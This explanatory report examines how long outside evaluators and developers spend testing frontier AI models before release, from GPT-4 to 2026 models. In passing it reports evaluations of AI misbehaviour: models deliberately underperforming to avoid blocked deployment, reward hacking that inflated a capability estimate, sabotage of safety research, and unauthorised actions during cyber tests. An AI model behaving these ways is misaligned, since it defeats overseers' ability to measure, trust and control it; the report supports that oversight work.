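# Time and staff spent testing frontier AI models before release: the public evidence

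## How a model is tested before release and what can be counted

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable available when it is built. Before a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google releases one, its staff test what the model can do, whether it could help someone cause serious harm, and how well its safeguards work. Outside organisations often test it too. The developer then usually publishes a system card, a document that reports the tests, the risks and the safeguards.

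It is hard to find out how much effort goes into testing a model before release. Public documents since GPT-4 in 2023 contain many figures, but they are of different kinds, such as a number of weeks, a number of experts, or the date an evaluator first got access. Anyone comparing the figures needs to know which part of the process each one describes.

### From first checkpoint to public release

Training produces a series of checkpoints, which are saved versions of the model. The earliest are often too undeveloped for much testing, but developers can still watch for warning signs. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, reports in *Frontier Capability Assessments* that some developers run automated measurements that take few resources throughout training, such as how well the model predicts the next piece of a scientific text. Testers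 examine the model more closely if the results differ from the pattern of earlier models, and may test it more lightly if they don't.

The main testing starts once there is a candidate for release, or something close to one. The Forum describes three levels of testing. In a relative capability assessment, testers run mostly automated benchmarks and compare the scores with those of an earlier model, which takes days. A bottleneck assessment tests for a particular skill that experts think a would-be attacker lacks, such as the ability to get a novice through laboratory work. The Forum estimates that this takes a few days to a couple of weeks from when the testers receive the candidate, and longer if they find something worrying. A threat simulation is more demanding still. Novices work through a safe imitation of part of an attack, some with the model and some without, and researchers measure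 the difference. The Forum doubts that this is feasible for every model.

Much of the work in testing is elicitation, meaning the prompting, tooling and tuning needed to bring out what a model can do. A model may fail a task because it lacks the skill, because the testers prompted it poorly, or because it refused. To limit refusals, some developers keep a version that rarely refuses and use it only for testing.

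When these tests suggest that a model has crossed a threshold of dangerous capability, the developer adds safeguards and tests those too. This testing includes red teaming, in which people or programs try to make the model behave harmfully or to get past its safeguards. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that the company found no critical-severity jailbreak (a method of getting round the safeguards) for Fable 5.1, and that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models.

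Outside evaluators, meaning organisations other than the developer, can join at several of these points. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes three arrangements: outsiders run their own tests, outsiders review the company's methods, or specialists such as biologists try the model on problems from their own work and score how much it helped. OpenAI also says there that it has supported evaluations of early checkpoints since GPT-4. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), however, reports that across the industry, outsiders until recently often tested the final checkpoint, shortly before release. Both accounts may be true of different models. In September 2026 OpenAI said it would let outside groups assess models during training as well, but Constantin's *OpenAI will let outside groups test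 its models during training* (2026) reports that it named no partner and set no terms of access.

Testers' findings can lead developers to repair the model or the test itself. Before OpenAI launched gpt-oss, whose weights anyone can download and modify, outside reviewers spent several weeks on the company's worst-case misuse experiments, and OpenAI changed the experiments in response. Each repair to a model produces a new checkpoint, and someone has to decide how much of the testing to repeat. Some developers are exploring ways to test a nearby checkpoint and use automated measurements to confirm that later changes stay small, but the Forum says these techniques are not yet reliable. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that a long testing period makes the problem worse, because a model can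 change so much over 20 business days that the tested version no longer resembles the released one closely enough.

The developer then decides whether to release the model. It may keep the people who make this decision separate from those who run the tests, which spares the testers some of the pressure of a launch. A developer may decide against general release. Anthropic wrote in its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview that it had withheld general release because of a large increase in capability, and was offering the model only to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity.

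Testing and release can overlap. A developer may give trusted partners early access while its in-house tests continue, and its own staff may be using the model in their daily work (internal deployment). This makes "before release" less precise than it sounds. Testing also continues after launch, partly because users keep finding better ways to prompt a model and may discover abilities that the original testers missed.

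### The main outside evaluators

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that measures how much a model can do on its own, especially in software and AI research. Its best-known measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled human would need, that a model completes with a given probability, usually 50%. For an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, METR (2026) had access to the final checkpoint and the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works towards an answer. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* also lists assessments with no company involvement, such as an assessment of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model. METR takes no payment for this work but accepts model access and tokens, the units of text companies use to measure usage.

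Apollo Research looks for scheming, which its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) defines as a model covertly working against its developers in pursuit of goals they did not intend. In one test, Apollo led GPT-5.5 to understand that high scores might block its deployment, to see whether it would fail on purpose. The model answered correctly. But OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that Apollo also read the model's reasoning and, in 52% of those samples, found moderate or stronger signs that it suspected an alignment test. This makes the good result harder to interpret.

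The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a government body with a broad remit. Its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written when it was called the AI Safety Institute, lists its areas of testing as chemical, biological and cyber misuse, effects on society, autonomous action and the strength of safeguards. The institute now also tests alignment. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) placed four models in the role of research assistant at a simulated AI company and examined whether they would sabotage safety research. The institute also runs cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for a model to attack. Anthropic included results from one in its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.

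Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 lists red teaming with CAISI among its biological tests, and OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* credits both institutes with work on capability assessments and on safeguards against biological misuse. Politics can affect the institutes' access to models. In October, The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) relayed a Telegraph report that the Trump administration had dropped its request that American developers not share unreleased models with the British institute.

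SecureBio specialises in biological risk. Its Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions on practical laboratory work, especially troubleshooting experiments. SecureBio also gives the model tasks to complete with software tools, and its scientists hold open-ended conversations with the model to find out what information it can provide and which requests it refuses.

### Four measures of effort

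Reports on testing confuse four quantities. The right-hand column gives their values in an invented case.

| Measure | What it counts | Invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar time | Time from the first usable checkpoint to public release | Six weeks |
| Access window | The period in which an evaluator can use the model before release | Ten days |
| Active testing time | The part of the access window in which the evaluator runs and analyses tests | Five days |
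| Person-hours | The number of people multiplied by the hours each worked | 400 hours |

Suppose a developer has its first usable checkpoint on a Monday and releases the model exactly six weeks later. An outside evaluator has access for ten days, from the Monday of the fifth week through the Wednesday of the sixth. The evaluator loses two days to the weekend, the first working day to getting the connection to work, and two more to waiting for a replacement checkpoint. Ten people each work eight hours a day on the remaining five days, for a total of 400 person-hours.

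The developer can now announce that testing took six weeks, the evaluator can write that it had ten days, and someone at the evaluator can mention 400 hours in a talk. All three statements are true, but the evaluator had no access for the first four of the six weeks. The 400 hours exceed the 240 hours in ten days because they are person-hours, which measure the amount of work, not how long it took. Two people working 40-hour weeks for five weeks would also total 400 person-hours.

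Real reports rarely give enough information to fill in the whole table. SecureBio's report on GPT-5.5 gives more detail than most, including a testing window of 2 to 9 April 2026 and about 22 hours of manual interaction by three experts. The 22 hours cover only the conversations. They exclude the time staff spent preparing and checking automated work such as SecureBio's virology test, which was run at least ten times and produced more than 3,000 answers.

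### Why equal windows can hide unequal work

An evaluator who gets access to a model seven days before launch has less than seven days to test it, because that time must also cover setting up, checking the results and reporting early enough for the developer to act on them. The blogger miclchen warns against equating access time with testing time in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. According to UK AISI's account of its own methods, its lightest tier of tests is automated and takes a few days to run, but the whole process, including quality assurance and reporting, takes one to two weeks. On that schedule, a team with seven days might run the light tests and still be checking the results at launch. The standard tier adds manual work and some expert red teaming, and its tests alone take one to two weeks. The most intensive tier can take several weeks.

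Two teams with the same seven days can also do very different amounts of work, most obviously because one may have more staff. Charnock and colleagues treat longer access as more expert hours, but they say this assumes constant staffing, and actual staffing may vary a lot. Preparation matters too. A team with a finished set of tests can start on the first morning, but a team may lose half the week if it has to adapt its software to a new model.

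Testing also takes machine time. An evaluator with more computation can let the model work longer on each task, and the model sometimes scores higher as a result. OpenAI reports in its playbook that in UK AISI's cyber range tests, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still climbing at the top budget.

Reviewing what a model did during a test takes staff time, but it can substantially change the result. METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at roughly 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the successes came from reward hacking, in which a model gets credit through a shortcut instead of doing the task, and the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

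### What each kind of source can show

Evaluators' own reports are the best evidence on outside testing because the people who did the work wrote them. These people are best placed to give dates, headcounts and hours, though they don't always do so. The summary of METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol lists the versions and materials METR received but gives no dates or hours, and OpenAI had to approve the text before publication.

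System cards come next, and they are often the only signed source on testing inside the company. They are good sources on which tests the developer ran and which outsiders took part, but the developer chooses what goes in and has an interest in appearing thorough. A card and an evaluator's report can also give different lengths for what looks like the same exercise. For OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, miclchen found 15 days in the system card and three weeks in METR's report. Both figures could be correct, because they may be counted from different start or end dates.

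Surveys, which rank third, put the same questions to several companies, so a missing answer stands out. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, OpenAI answered that outside assessors had received early checkpoints of o3 as well as the final launch candidates. This is useful, but it is the company's own account. The question asked for the names of organisations and the risks they covered, so it is a poor way to learn how many hours anyone worked.

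Anonymous press accounts are the weakest of the four. A reader usually can't tell what the unnamed person saw, which version of the model the claim concerns, or whether "days" means how long testers had access or how long they spent testing. But an employee who thinks a company rushed its tests may only be willing to say so anonymously. These accounts are best treated as leads, and they are much stronger when a named evaluator's dates match them.

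## OpenAI's testing from GPT-4 to o3

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it gave testers from months for GPT-4, released in March 2023, to days for o3, which it was about to release. Other outlets soon repeated the comparison, including Semafor in *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). Both figures can be checked against OpenAI's own documents, and what happened with GPT-4o, released between the two models, helps explain why testers were complaining.

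### What GPT-4's six months covered

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and began recruiting outside experts to test it that month, according to its *GPT-4 System Card*. It released the model in mid-March 2023, about seven months later. OpenAI wrote that it had spent "six months on safety research, risk assessment, and iteration" before the launch. A data page on the model, *GPT-4*, quotes the same sentence with "eight months" instead, which is the total if August and March both count as whole months.

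Whichever number is right, calling the whole period "testing" also counts the time OpenAI spent improving the model and its safeguards. "Iteration" meant that experts looked for harmful behaviour, OpenAI changed the model or its safeguards, and the experts tried again. OpenAI trained the model further on people's rankings of its answers. It also used GPT-4 itself as a grader, to reward the model for refusing requests it should refuse and for answering harmless ones. Meanwhile, it trained classifiers to help detect abuse after launch. By OpenAI's own measure, this work made a large difference, since the released model was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for forbidden content.

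The six-month figure also leaves out some testing. OpenAI said in a footnote that certain safety work, including tests of earlier checkpoints, had begun before the six months did. OpenAI said it also waited because it worried that a launch would push competitors to hurry and lower their safety standards. It asked expert forecasters how the timing of the launch might affect this, and they predicted that waiting another six months would help.

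The description of GPT-4's six months of pre-release work got simpler as people repeated it. In launch week, Fortune (2023) described six months of fine-tuning for safety and ease of use. Two months later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified before a Senate subcommittee. SiliconANGLE (2023) reported him as saying that OpenAI had held GPT-4 back for more than six months to test and improve it, while GeekWire summarised the same testimony as six months of "evaluations and testing". People later used this shorter description, which leaves out the improvements, when comparing GPT-4 with o3.

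Six months is also a calendar span, from which we can infer little about the hours each tester worked. Murgia (2023), in *OpenAI's red team*, interviewed more than a dozen of the outside experts and reported that each spent between 10 and 40 hours on the model over several months. At eight hours a day, that is between just over one and five days of work. An expert on GPT-4 may therefore have spent no more hours testing than someone who had access to o3 for one busy week.

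Still, 40 hours spread over several months are probably more useful than 40 hours in one week, because the expert can think between sessions and come back to check whether a fix worked. Lauren Kahn, a research fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who tested GPT-4 for military uses, and other security testers found that its answers became considerably safer during the exercise. A tester who has one version for five days can't observe such a change.

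Despite the long testing period, the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that examined whether GPT-4 could copy itself and acquire resources without human help, never had the launch version. OpenAI ran its own adversarial tests on that version on 10 March 2023, only days before release, though it had tested similar versions earlier. It acknowledged that the centre's lack of access mattered, because the launch version could take in longer texts and was better at solving problems, and weaknesses in both areas had limited the earlier versions. OpenAI wrote that the centre would need to test the final version, and to fine-tune it (train it further for the task), before anyone could reach a reliable judgement. The testing of earlier checkpoints that people complained about in 2025 had therefore also happened with GPT-4.

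### GPT-4o: ten weeks of red teaming and one week of tests

OpenAI launched GPT-4o, a model that handles speech and images as well as text, on 13 May 2024 and published its system card on 8 August. According to the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), outside red teamers had access to successive versions of the model from early March through late June. Only about the first ten of those roughly sixteen weeks came before the launch. miclchen similarly estimates about two and a half months, and notes that this is based on the dates of the whole exercise, not on any one person's access.

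Red teaming continued for six weeks after GPT-4o's launch, mostly, it seems, because OpenAI did not release everything at once. OpenAI divided the work into four phases, starting with early checkpoints and single exchanges and ending with final candidates that testers spoke to in real time through the iPhone app. OpenAI has said that it held back some multimedia features at first to continue its safety work, which would fit a last phase devoted to voice. The card has no dates for the separate phases, so readers cannot tell how far the testers had got by 13 May. GPT-4o did not get four months of testing before release, but it would be unfair to treat all the later work as too late.

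OpenAI separately tested GPT-4o for catastrophic risks, such as helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks. The framework for these tests came out of OpenAI's "preparedness" work, which it announced in late 2023 and which was meant to bring scientific rigour to the study of such risks. GPT-4o was the first major opportunity to apply the framework. The Washington Post reported in a 2024 article, republished by the Sun Journal, that testers compressed the evaluations into a single week despite complaints from employees.

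Three people the Post did not name said that members of the safety team felt pressure to hurry to meet a May launch date that OpenAI's leaders had set. The company had invited staff to a launch party before the tests had begun. "We basically failed at the process," one of the three said. William Saunders, a research engineer who had left in February, described in a podcast interview a pattern of rushing safety work to meet shipping dates. Many employees expected the model to pass but were dismayed that the company seemed to be treating its new procedure as an afterthought.

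These anonymous complaints are stronger evidence than usual because a member of OpenAI's preparedness team, also speaking anonymously, confirmed to the Post that the evaluations took place during one week. This person thought the week was enough to complete the tests, but admitted that the timing had been "squeezed" and was not the best way to do it. OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process" but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

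The team member also described preparations that make the week of testing look better. The team began dry runs a few weeks before the launch so that it could start testing as soon as it had the model. It booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. In April it had also agreed with the company's leaders, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested.

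This was sensible planning, and the fallback would have let OpenAI respond to a bad result by changing what it released instead of cancelling the launch. But preparation could not shorten the time needed to interpret the results, and the team had to warn the Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that reviews the results and advises the company's leaders, that the group would have limited time for this.

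This is consistent with the system card, because the ten weeks were for red teaming, much of it exploratory and concerned with speech, while the single week was for tests of catastrophic risk, which mostly used text and images. The single week is more revealing because OpenAI designed those tests to catch the worst outcomes. Held said that OpenAI had committed to giving the process more time in future.

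### The Financial Times report of April 2025

The Financial Times' *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025) suggested that OpenAI had reduced the time it spent on safety testing. It appeared on 11 April 2025, eleven months after the launch of GPT-4o and five days before OpenAI published the system card for o3 and a smaller model, o4-mini.

The report relied on eight people. Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) described them as familiar with the matter and said OpenAI had recently given its staff and outside groups "just days" for their evaluations. TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025) described the eight as the testers themselves. The difference matters a little because people who ran the tests would know more about the deadline than people who heard about it. Some testers reportedly had less than a week for o3.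 By the same account, GPT-4 had received six months of testing.

The eight said testing had become less thorough and had fewer resources because OpenAI wanted to release models faster to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI. One person who was testing a model at the time called this reckless. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* repeated the tester's remark: "This is when we should be more cautious, not less." Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who spoke under his own name, said no law required companies to tell the public what their models could do.

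Three more specific criticisms are easier to assess than the general one.

Testers found some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities only after two months. If finding them takes that long, a test lasting a few days would miss them. Andrew White, a chemical engineer who tested GPT-4, got it to propose a new nerve agent and then find somewhere to make it, but only after connecting it to scientific papers and a directory of chemical manufacturers. An expert may well need a while to think of trying that, which could explain why some capabilities were found late.

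However, GPT-4 is a poor guide to how long the same discovery would take today, because its testers were working out what to look for as they went. Once somebody has found a dangerous ability, others can write a test for it and run that test on the next model in an afternoon. But they can't write a test for an ability that no one has thought of yet, and such abilities are likely to turn up in new models. The two-month finding is therefore a weak argument against running the standard tests quickly, though it is a much better argument against relying on them alone.

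The second criticism was about fine-tuning. To see how dangerous a model could become if someone set out to misuse it, testers can train a copy on specialised data, for example about viruses, and measure what it can do. This is slow and expensive because it requires custom data and outside experts. OpenAI had committed to doing it, but the Financial Times reported that it had done so only with older and less capable models. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* found some support for this in OpenAI's safety report on o3-mini, an earlier and smaller model. For one biological task, the only result in that report from a fine-tuned model was for GPT-4o.

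OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* answers this only in part. OpenAI wrote that it had used custom training on o3 where relevant, giving the example of a "helpful-only" version that answers dangerous questions instead of refusing them. Testing that version shows which dangerous questions the model can already answer, but not how much more a malicious user could train it to do, which was the point of the original commitment.

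The third criticism was that OpenAI tested earlier checkpoints rather than the models it released. A former technical employee called this bad practice. OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. For o3, it also reported running evaluations throughout training and a final round of automated tests on the launch candidates. Testing earlier checkpoints is reasonable if the later changes are small, but only OpenAI could know whether they were. For GPT-4, the company had described improvements between the tested and released versions that affected the risk being tested.

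OpenAI said its testing had become more efficient because automated tests now did more of the work, but it did not deny that testing had become shorter. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, thought the company had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI also said that no agreed standard required fine-tuning, and that the company followed best practice and was open about its methods.

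The automation argument is most plausible for tests that have already been written. A computer can put thousands of questions to a model overnight, and OpenAI had far more finished tests in 2025 than in 2022. Automation helps much less with the exploratory work that took GPT-4's testers months, or with the interpretation that the Safety Advisory Group had to rush in 2024.

The headline comparison also uses two different measures. Six months is roughly the calendar time from the end of GPT-4's training to its release, including the repairs, while "just days" is how long some of o3's testers had access to it. The models can't be compared on calendar time because OpenAI's card for o3 doesn't give the date training ended. Access windows are easier to compare. Outside experts worked with GPT-4 over several months, and the known periods for o3 run from less than a week to about three weeks. That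 is a real reduction, though it is smaller than the one in the headline and doesn't measure how many hours people worked.

### Four statements about o3

The figure of three weeks comes from METR, and it is one of three statements about o3 that seem to contradict the Financial Times.

| Statement | Who made it | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| "Just days", and less than a week for some | People who spoke to the Financial Times | Time that some testers had |
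| 15 days | OpenAI, in the system card | METR's work on earlier checkpoints of o3 and o4-mini |
| Three weeks | METR, as quoted by miclchen | The work that METR described in its own report |
| More than two weeks | OpenAI, answering the Future of Life Institute | The longest continuous access that any one outside evaluator had |

The survey answer implies an upper limit, because the institute offered fixed options and the next one up was "more than three weeks". If OpenAI chose correctly, the longest access was more than 14 days but no more than 21. METR's 15 days falls near the bottom of that range.

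The 15 days and the three weeks seem to describe the same work, but they can't both be calendar time measured from the same start to the same finish. The simplest explanation is that the 15 days are working days, since three weeks contain 15 of them. That would make both numbers exactly right, but it is only a guess from the arithmetic. Alternatively, OpenAI may have counted the days on which METR was testing the models, while METR included the time it spent on analysis and writing.

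The Financial Times account is consistent with the other three if "some testers" means some but not all. Several outside groups had early access, including METR, Apollo Research, the cybersecurity firm Pattern Labs and the American and British government institutes, and OpenAI's own staff were also running tests. The system card gives a duration for only one of these outside groups, METR, so any of the others could have had five days while METR had fifteen.

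All four statements could also be true if they refer to different versions of the model. OpenAI said it gave outside assessors both early checkpoints and the final candidates for launch, but METR spent its 15 days on the earlier ones. A group could have had a couple of weeks with an early o3 and then only days with something close to the released model. In that case, a tester who told a reporter about the days and the company that wrote about the weeks may both have been honest. This would also explain why the complaints about time and about checkpoints came up together, though no published account confirms it.

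At least one outside tester, METR, had more than a week. OpenAI described METR's work as complete in a card published on 16 April, so even on the shorter count METR must have started by about the beginning of the month, more than a week before the Financial Times article appeared. OpenAI's own testing of o3 also lasted more than a few days, if its account of evaluations throughout training is true. The 15 days refer to the work of a single outside group, not to the length of OpenAI's own testing.

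OpenAI's answer of "more than two weeks" does not refute the eight people's complaint, which was about the testers who had the least time. The institute asked about the longest access that any evaluator had, so the answer would be true even if every other evaluator had been given two days. METR's 15 days have the same limitation. The shortest access window for o3 could refute the complaint, but neither the system card nor the survey answer includes that figure.

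## How long outside evaluators had each model

For many models, there is a published figure for how long at least one outside evaluator had access, but nobody has published the shortest access window for o3. miclchen collected these figures for models from GPT-4 in 2023 to GPT-5.5 in April 2026. The AI model Claude Opus 4.6 did the research. miclchen spot-checked and corrected it, and advises readers to check the original documents.

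Two of the entries agree with other documents. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) gives the same dates for SecureBio's tests, 2 to 9 April. For GPT-4.5, miclchen quotes OpenAI as saying that METR had an earlier checkpoint for seven days. A copy of METR's page on Longterm Wiki adds that METR received the checkpoint a week before release, so the seven days were the last before launch. The other durations up to Claude Opus 4.6 come from miclchen's reading of system cards and evaluators' reports, which miclchen usually quotes. The least supported is a two-week figure for a group that tested GPT-5 against prompt injection (instructions hidden in material that a model reads), because miclchen quotes nothing to support it.

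miclchen also left out every model without a public duration, which makes the record look more complete than it is. METR's *Evaluation reports* lists ten reports that METR wrote in partnership with developers between March 2023 and November 2025. miclchen has a METR duration for only six of them. The other four cover GPT-4 and an early Claude, GPT-4o, the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and o1 together with a later Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

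The table below includes some of the gaps and adds three models from 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview names METR and the research group Epoch AI as testers but gives no dates for their work. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) names SecureBio as a tester, also without dates. Ticong's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic declined to let UK AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release.

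"Missing" means the account named in the last column gives no figure. The table does not list every evaluator or model, and outsiders may well have tested models that are not in it.

| Model and release date | Evaluator | Access window | Active testing time | Version tested | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Outside experts | Missing; recruitment began about seven months before release | Missing | Missing | miclchen |
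| Gemini 1.5 Pro, February 2024 | Outside testing groups | "A number of weeks" | Missing | February 2024 checkpoint | miclchen |
| GPT-4o, 13 May 2024 | Outside red teamers | About ten weeks before launch, inferred from dates | Missing | Successive versions | miclchen |
| o1-mini, 12 September 2024 | METR | From 28 August, 15 days before launch | Up to 12 days | Missing | miclchen |
| o1-preview, 12 September 2024 | METR | From 3 September, nine days before launch | Up to six days | Missing | miclchen |
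| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | Seven days | Missing | Earlier checkpoint | miclchen, Longterm Wiki |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | Missing | Most of the work in one week | Missing | miclchen |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | Missing | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) | Missing | miclchen |
| GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | METR | From 10 July, 28 days before launch | Three weeks | Pre-release checkpoint | miclchen |
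| GPT-5 | Microsoft's AI red team | Missing | "Several weeks" | Multiple checkpoints | miclchen |
| GPT-5 | Prompt-injection red team | Missing | Two weeks | Missing | miclchen |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, 29 September 2025 | UK AISI | From 22 September, seven days before launch | Under a week | Early snapshot | miclchen |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Apollo Research | Missing | Under a week | Missing | miclchen |
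| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | From 4 November | Two weeks | Pre-release checkpoint | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 24 November 2025 | UK AISI | Missing | Eight days from 13 November | Missing | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | CAISI | One week | At least two to three days of red teaming | Missing | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | UK AISI | Three working days | Missing | Missing | miclchen |
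| Claude Opus 4.6 | CAISI | One week | Missing | Missing | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Apollo Research | From 24 January, 12 days before launch | Less than those 12 days; length missing | Two checkpoints | miclchen |
| Claude Mythos Preview, 7 April 2026 (limited release) | METR and Epoch AI | Missing | Missing | Missing | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.5, 23 April 2026 | SecureBio | At least the eight days of testing | 2 to 9 April | Two pre-release checkpoints | OpenAI |
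| GPT-5.5 | UK AISI and CAISI | Missing | Missing | Near-launch checkpoint and one that refused less | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.5 | Apollo Research | Missing | Missing | Near-final checkpoint | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.5 | Irregular | Missing | Missing | Missing | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, 9 July 2026 | METR | Missing | Missing | Final checkpoint and a "railfree" version | METR |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | SecureBio | Missing | Missing | Two pre-release checkpoints and a "railfree" version | OpenAI |
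| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | UK AISI | None before release | None before release | None before release | Ticong |

Every row but one is for an OpenAI or Anthropic model. The exception, from Google, is vague and dates from early 2024, when Google's testers could send requests to the model but not look inside it. miclchen lists no duration for any model from Meta or xAI, so we can't tell from the table whether those companies give outsiders more time or less. The Microsoft row also calls for caution, because Microsoft is OpenAI's largest investor and miclchen does not count it as an independent third party.

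### METR's time with OpenAI's models

The table lists more durations for METR than for any other evaluator, and METR's time with OpenAI's models grew for about a year. It had up to six days with o1-preview in September 2024 and a week with GPT-4.5 in February 2025. It had 15 days with o3 by one count and three weeks by another, then three weeks with GPT-5. The time fell to two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. So when the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its testing, at least one evaluator was getting more time than it had a few months earlier.

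Before that, the schedule for o1-preview was tight. METR received the model on a Tuesday, stopped testing the following Monday and published its report that Thursday, the day of the launch. It had at most five weekdays for testing and three days to finish the report. METR had received the smaller o1-mini six days before o1-preview, which may have let it sort out technical problems first.

For GPT-5, METR received its first checkpoint on 10 July 2025, shared preliminary results on 1 August, and published on 7 August, when OpenAI released the model. The stated three weeks match the 22 days from the first checkpoint to the preliminary results. miclchen could not tell whether METR still had access in the last six days, but even if it did, METR probably spent much of that time writing.

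The two weeks for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max are harder to match to the dates. METR received a checkpoint on 4 November, shared preliminary findings ten days later, on 14 November, and published on 19 November, after 15 days. It may have counted up to publication this time, or rounded up from nearly two working weeks. Counting to the preliminary results gives 22 days for GPT-5 and ten for Codex-Max, while counting to publication gives 28 and 15. By either count, METR had roughly twice as long with GPT-5.

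The GPT-5 evaluation benefited from more information about the model as well as a longer window. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) calls the evaluation a big step forward and gives two reasons. An AI system reviewed GPT-5's written reasoning, which helped METR judge whether the model was underperforming on purpose, and OpenAI answered a checklist of questions about whether the results could be misleading. Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown* quotes METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, who credited "increased access (plus improved evals science)" and praised OpenAI for sharing sensitive information. Barnes seems to have meant access to information at least as much as access to the model. An evaluator would have learned less in the same four weeks without the reasoning or the checklist, and would have struggled to use all that material in four days.

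METR's record with Anthropic is much thinner. METR wrote that it did most of its work on Claude 3.7 Sonnet in a single week, but the sentence miclchen quotes does not include the date. METR published the report on 4 April 2025, more than a month after the model's February release, so some of the work may have come after launch, in which case the row would be a poor measure of time before release.

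In 2026 Anthropic cited METR's testing of Claude Mythos Preview. It then wrote in its cards for Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 that METR's findings were consistent with its own conclusions about automated AI research. METR clearly still had access to Anthropic's models, but the latest METR duration in the table is for Codex-Max, from November 2025, so the table doesn't show whether METR's testing periods have since become longer or shorter.

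### The British and American institutes

The government institutes' testing periods are easiest to follow for Anthropic's models, three of which UK AISI tested in a little over four months. UK AISI received an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on Monday 22 September 2025, and Anthropic released the model seven days later. miclchen quotes a paper in which Stein and colleagues say UK AISI and Apollo had "less than a week" to evaluate it. This is consistent with the dates, since UK AISI had to finish before launch day and a weekend came just before it. Anthropic described the arrangement as "fairly short notice".

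Two months later, on 13 November, UK AISI began eight days of testing on Claude Opus 4.5. These were almost certainly calendar days, because eight working days would have run into launch day. Six of them were weekdays. The institute had three working days to test Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February 2026.

Counted in working days, the time therefore fell by half, from six days to three, which is a smaller proportional drop than from eight to three. Even the institute's lightest tier of tests takes one to two weeks in total, so three working days would be short for a full evaluation.

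Anthropic's short testing window for Opus 4.6 is easier to defend because the model came out only ten weeks after Opus 4.5. A team that has just tested one model can reuse its software and most of its tests on the next. If the second model is only a little better, three days of repeated tests may be enough to confirm that. But evaluators can't know how much better the new model is until they test it, and a short window leaves them little time to investigate unexpected results.

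CAISI, the American institute, had one week each with Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. According to miclchen's quotation, the week for Opus 4.5 included at least two to three days of red teaming. This is one of the few cases where a source reports part of the active work separately from the access window. For Opus 4.6, UK AISI had three working days, and a week normally contains five, so CAISI had about two more.

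The time between an evaluator's first access to a model and its release can be longer than the time spent testing. Apollo received one checkpoint of Opus 4.6 on Saturday 24 January 2026 and another on Monday 26 January, 12 and ten days before Anthropic released the model on 5 February. Apollo indicated that its actual testing window was shorter, and it declined to issue a formal assessment.

In September 2026, UK AISI was left out of pre-release testing of an Anthropic model for the first time, according to Kelly (2026) in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Later that month, Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, relayed reports that neither company would give the institute its new models, the second such refusal by Anthropic within a month.

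The reason is not clear. The American government reportedly asked that unreleased models not be shared with UK AISI, a request it later dropped, and this may be the whole explanation. But Ticong notes that UK AISI had been allowed to test Mythos 5 even though only selected American organisations could use that model. A few weeks before Mythos 5.1 came out, UK AISI had also reported 19 unauthorised actions by models in its cyber tests, 17 of them involving Mythos 5, and Anthropic had paused some outside cyber evaluations. Either event could have affected the decision.

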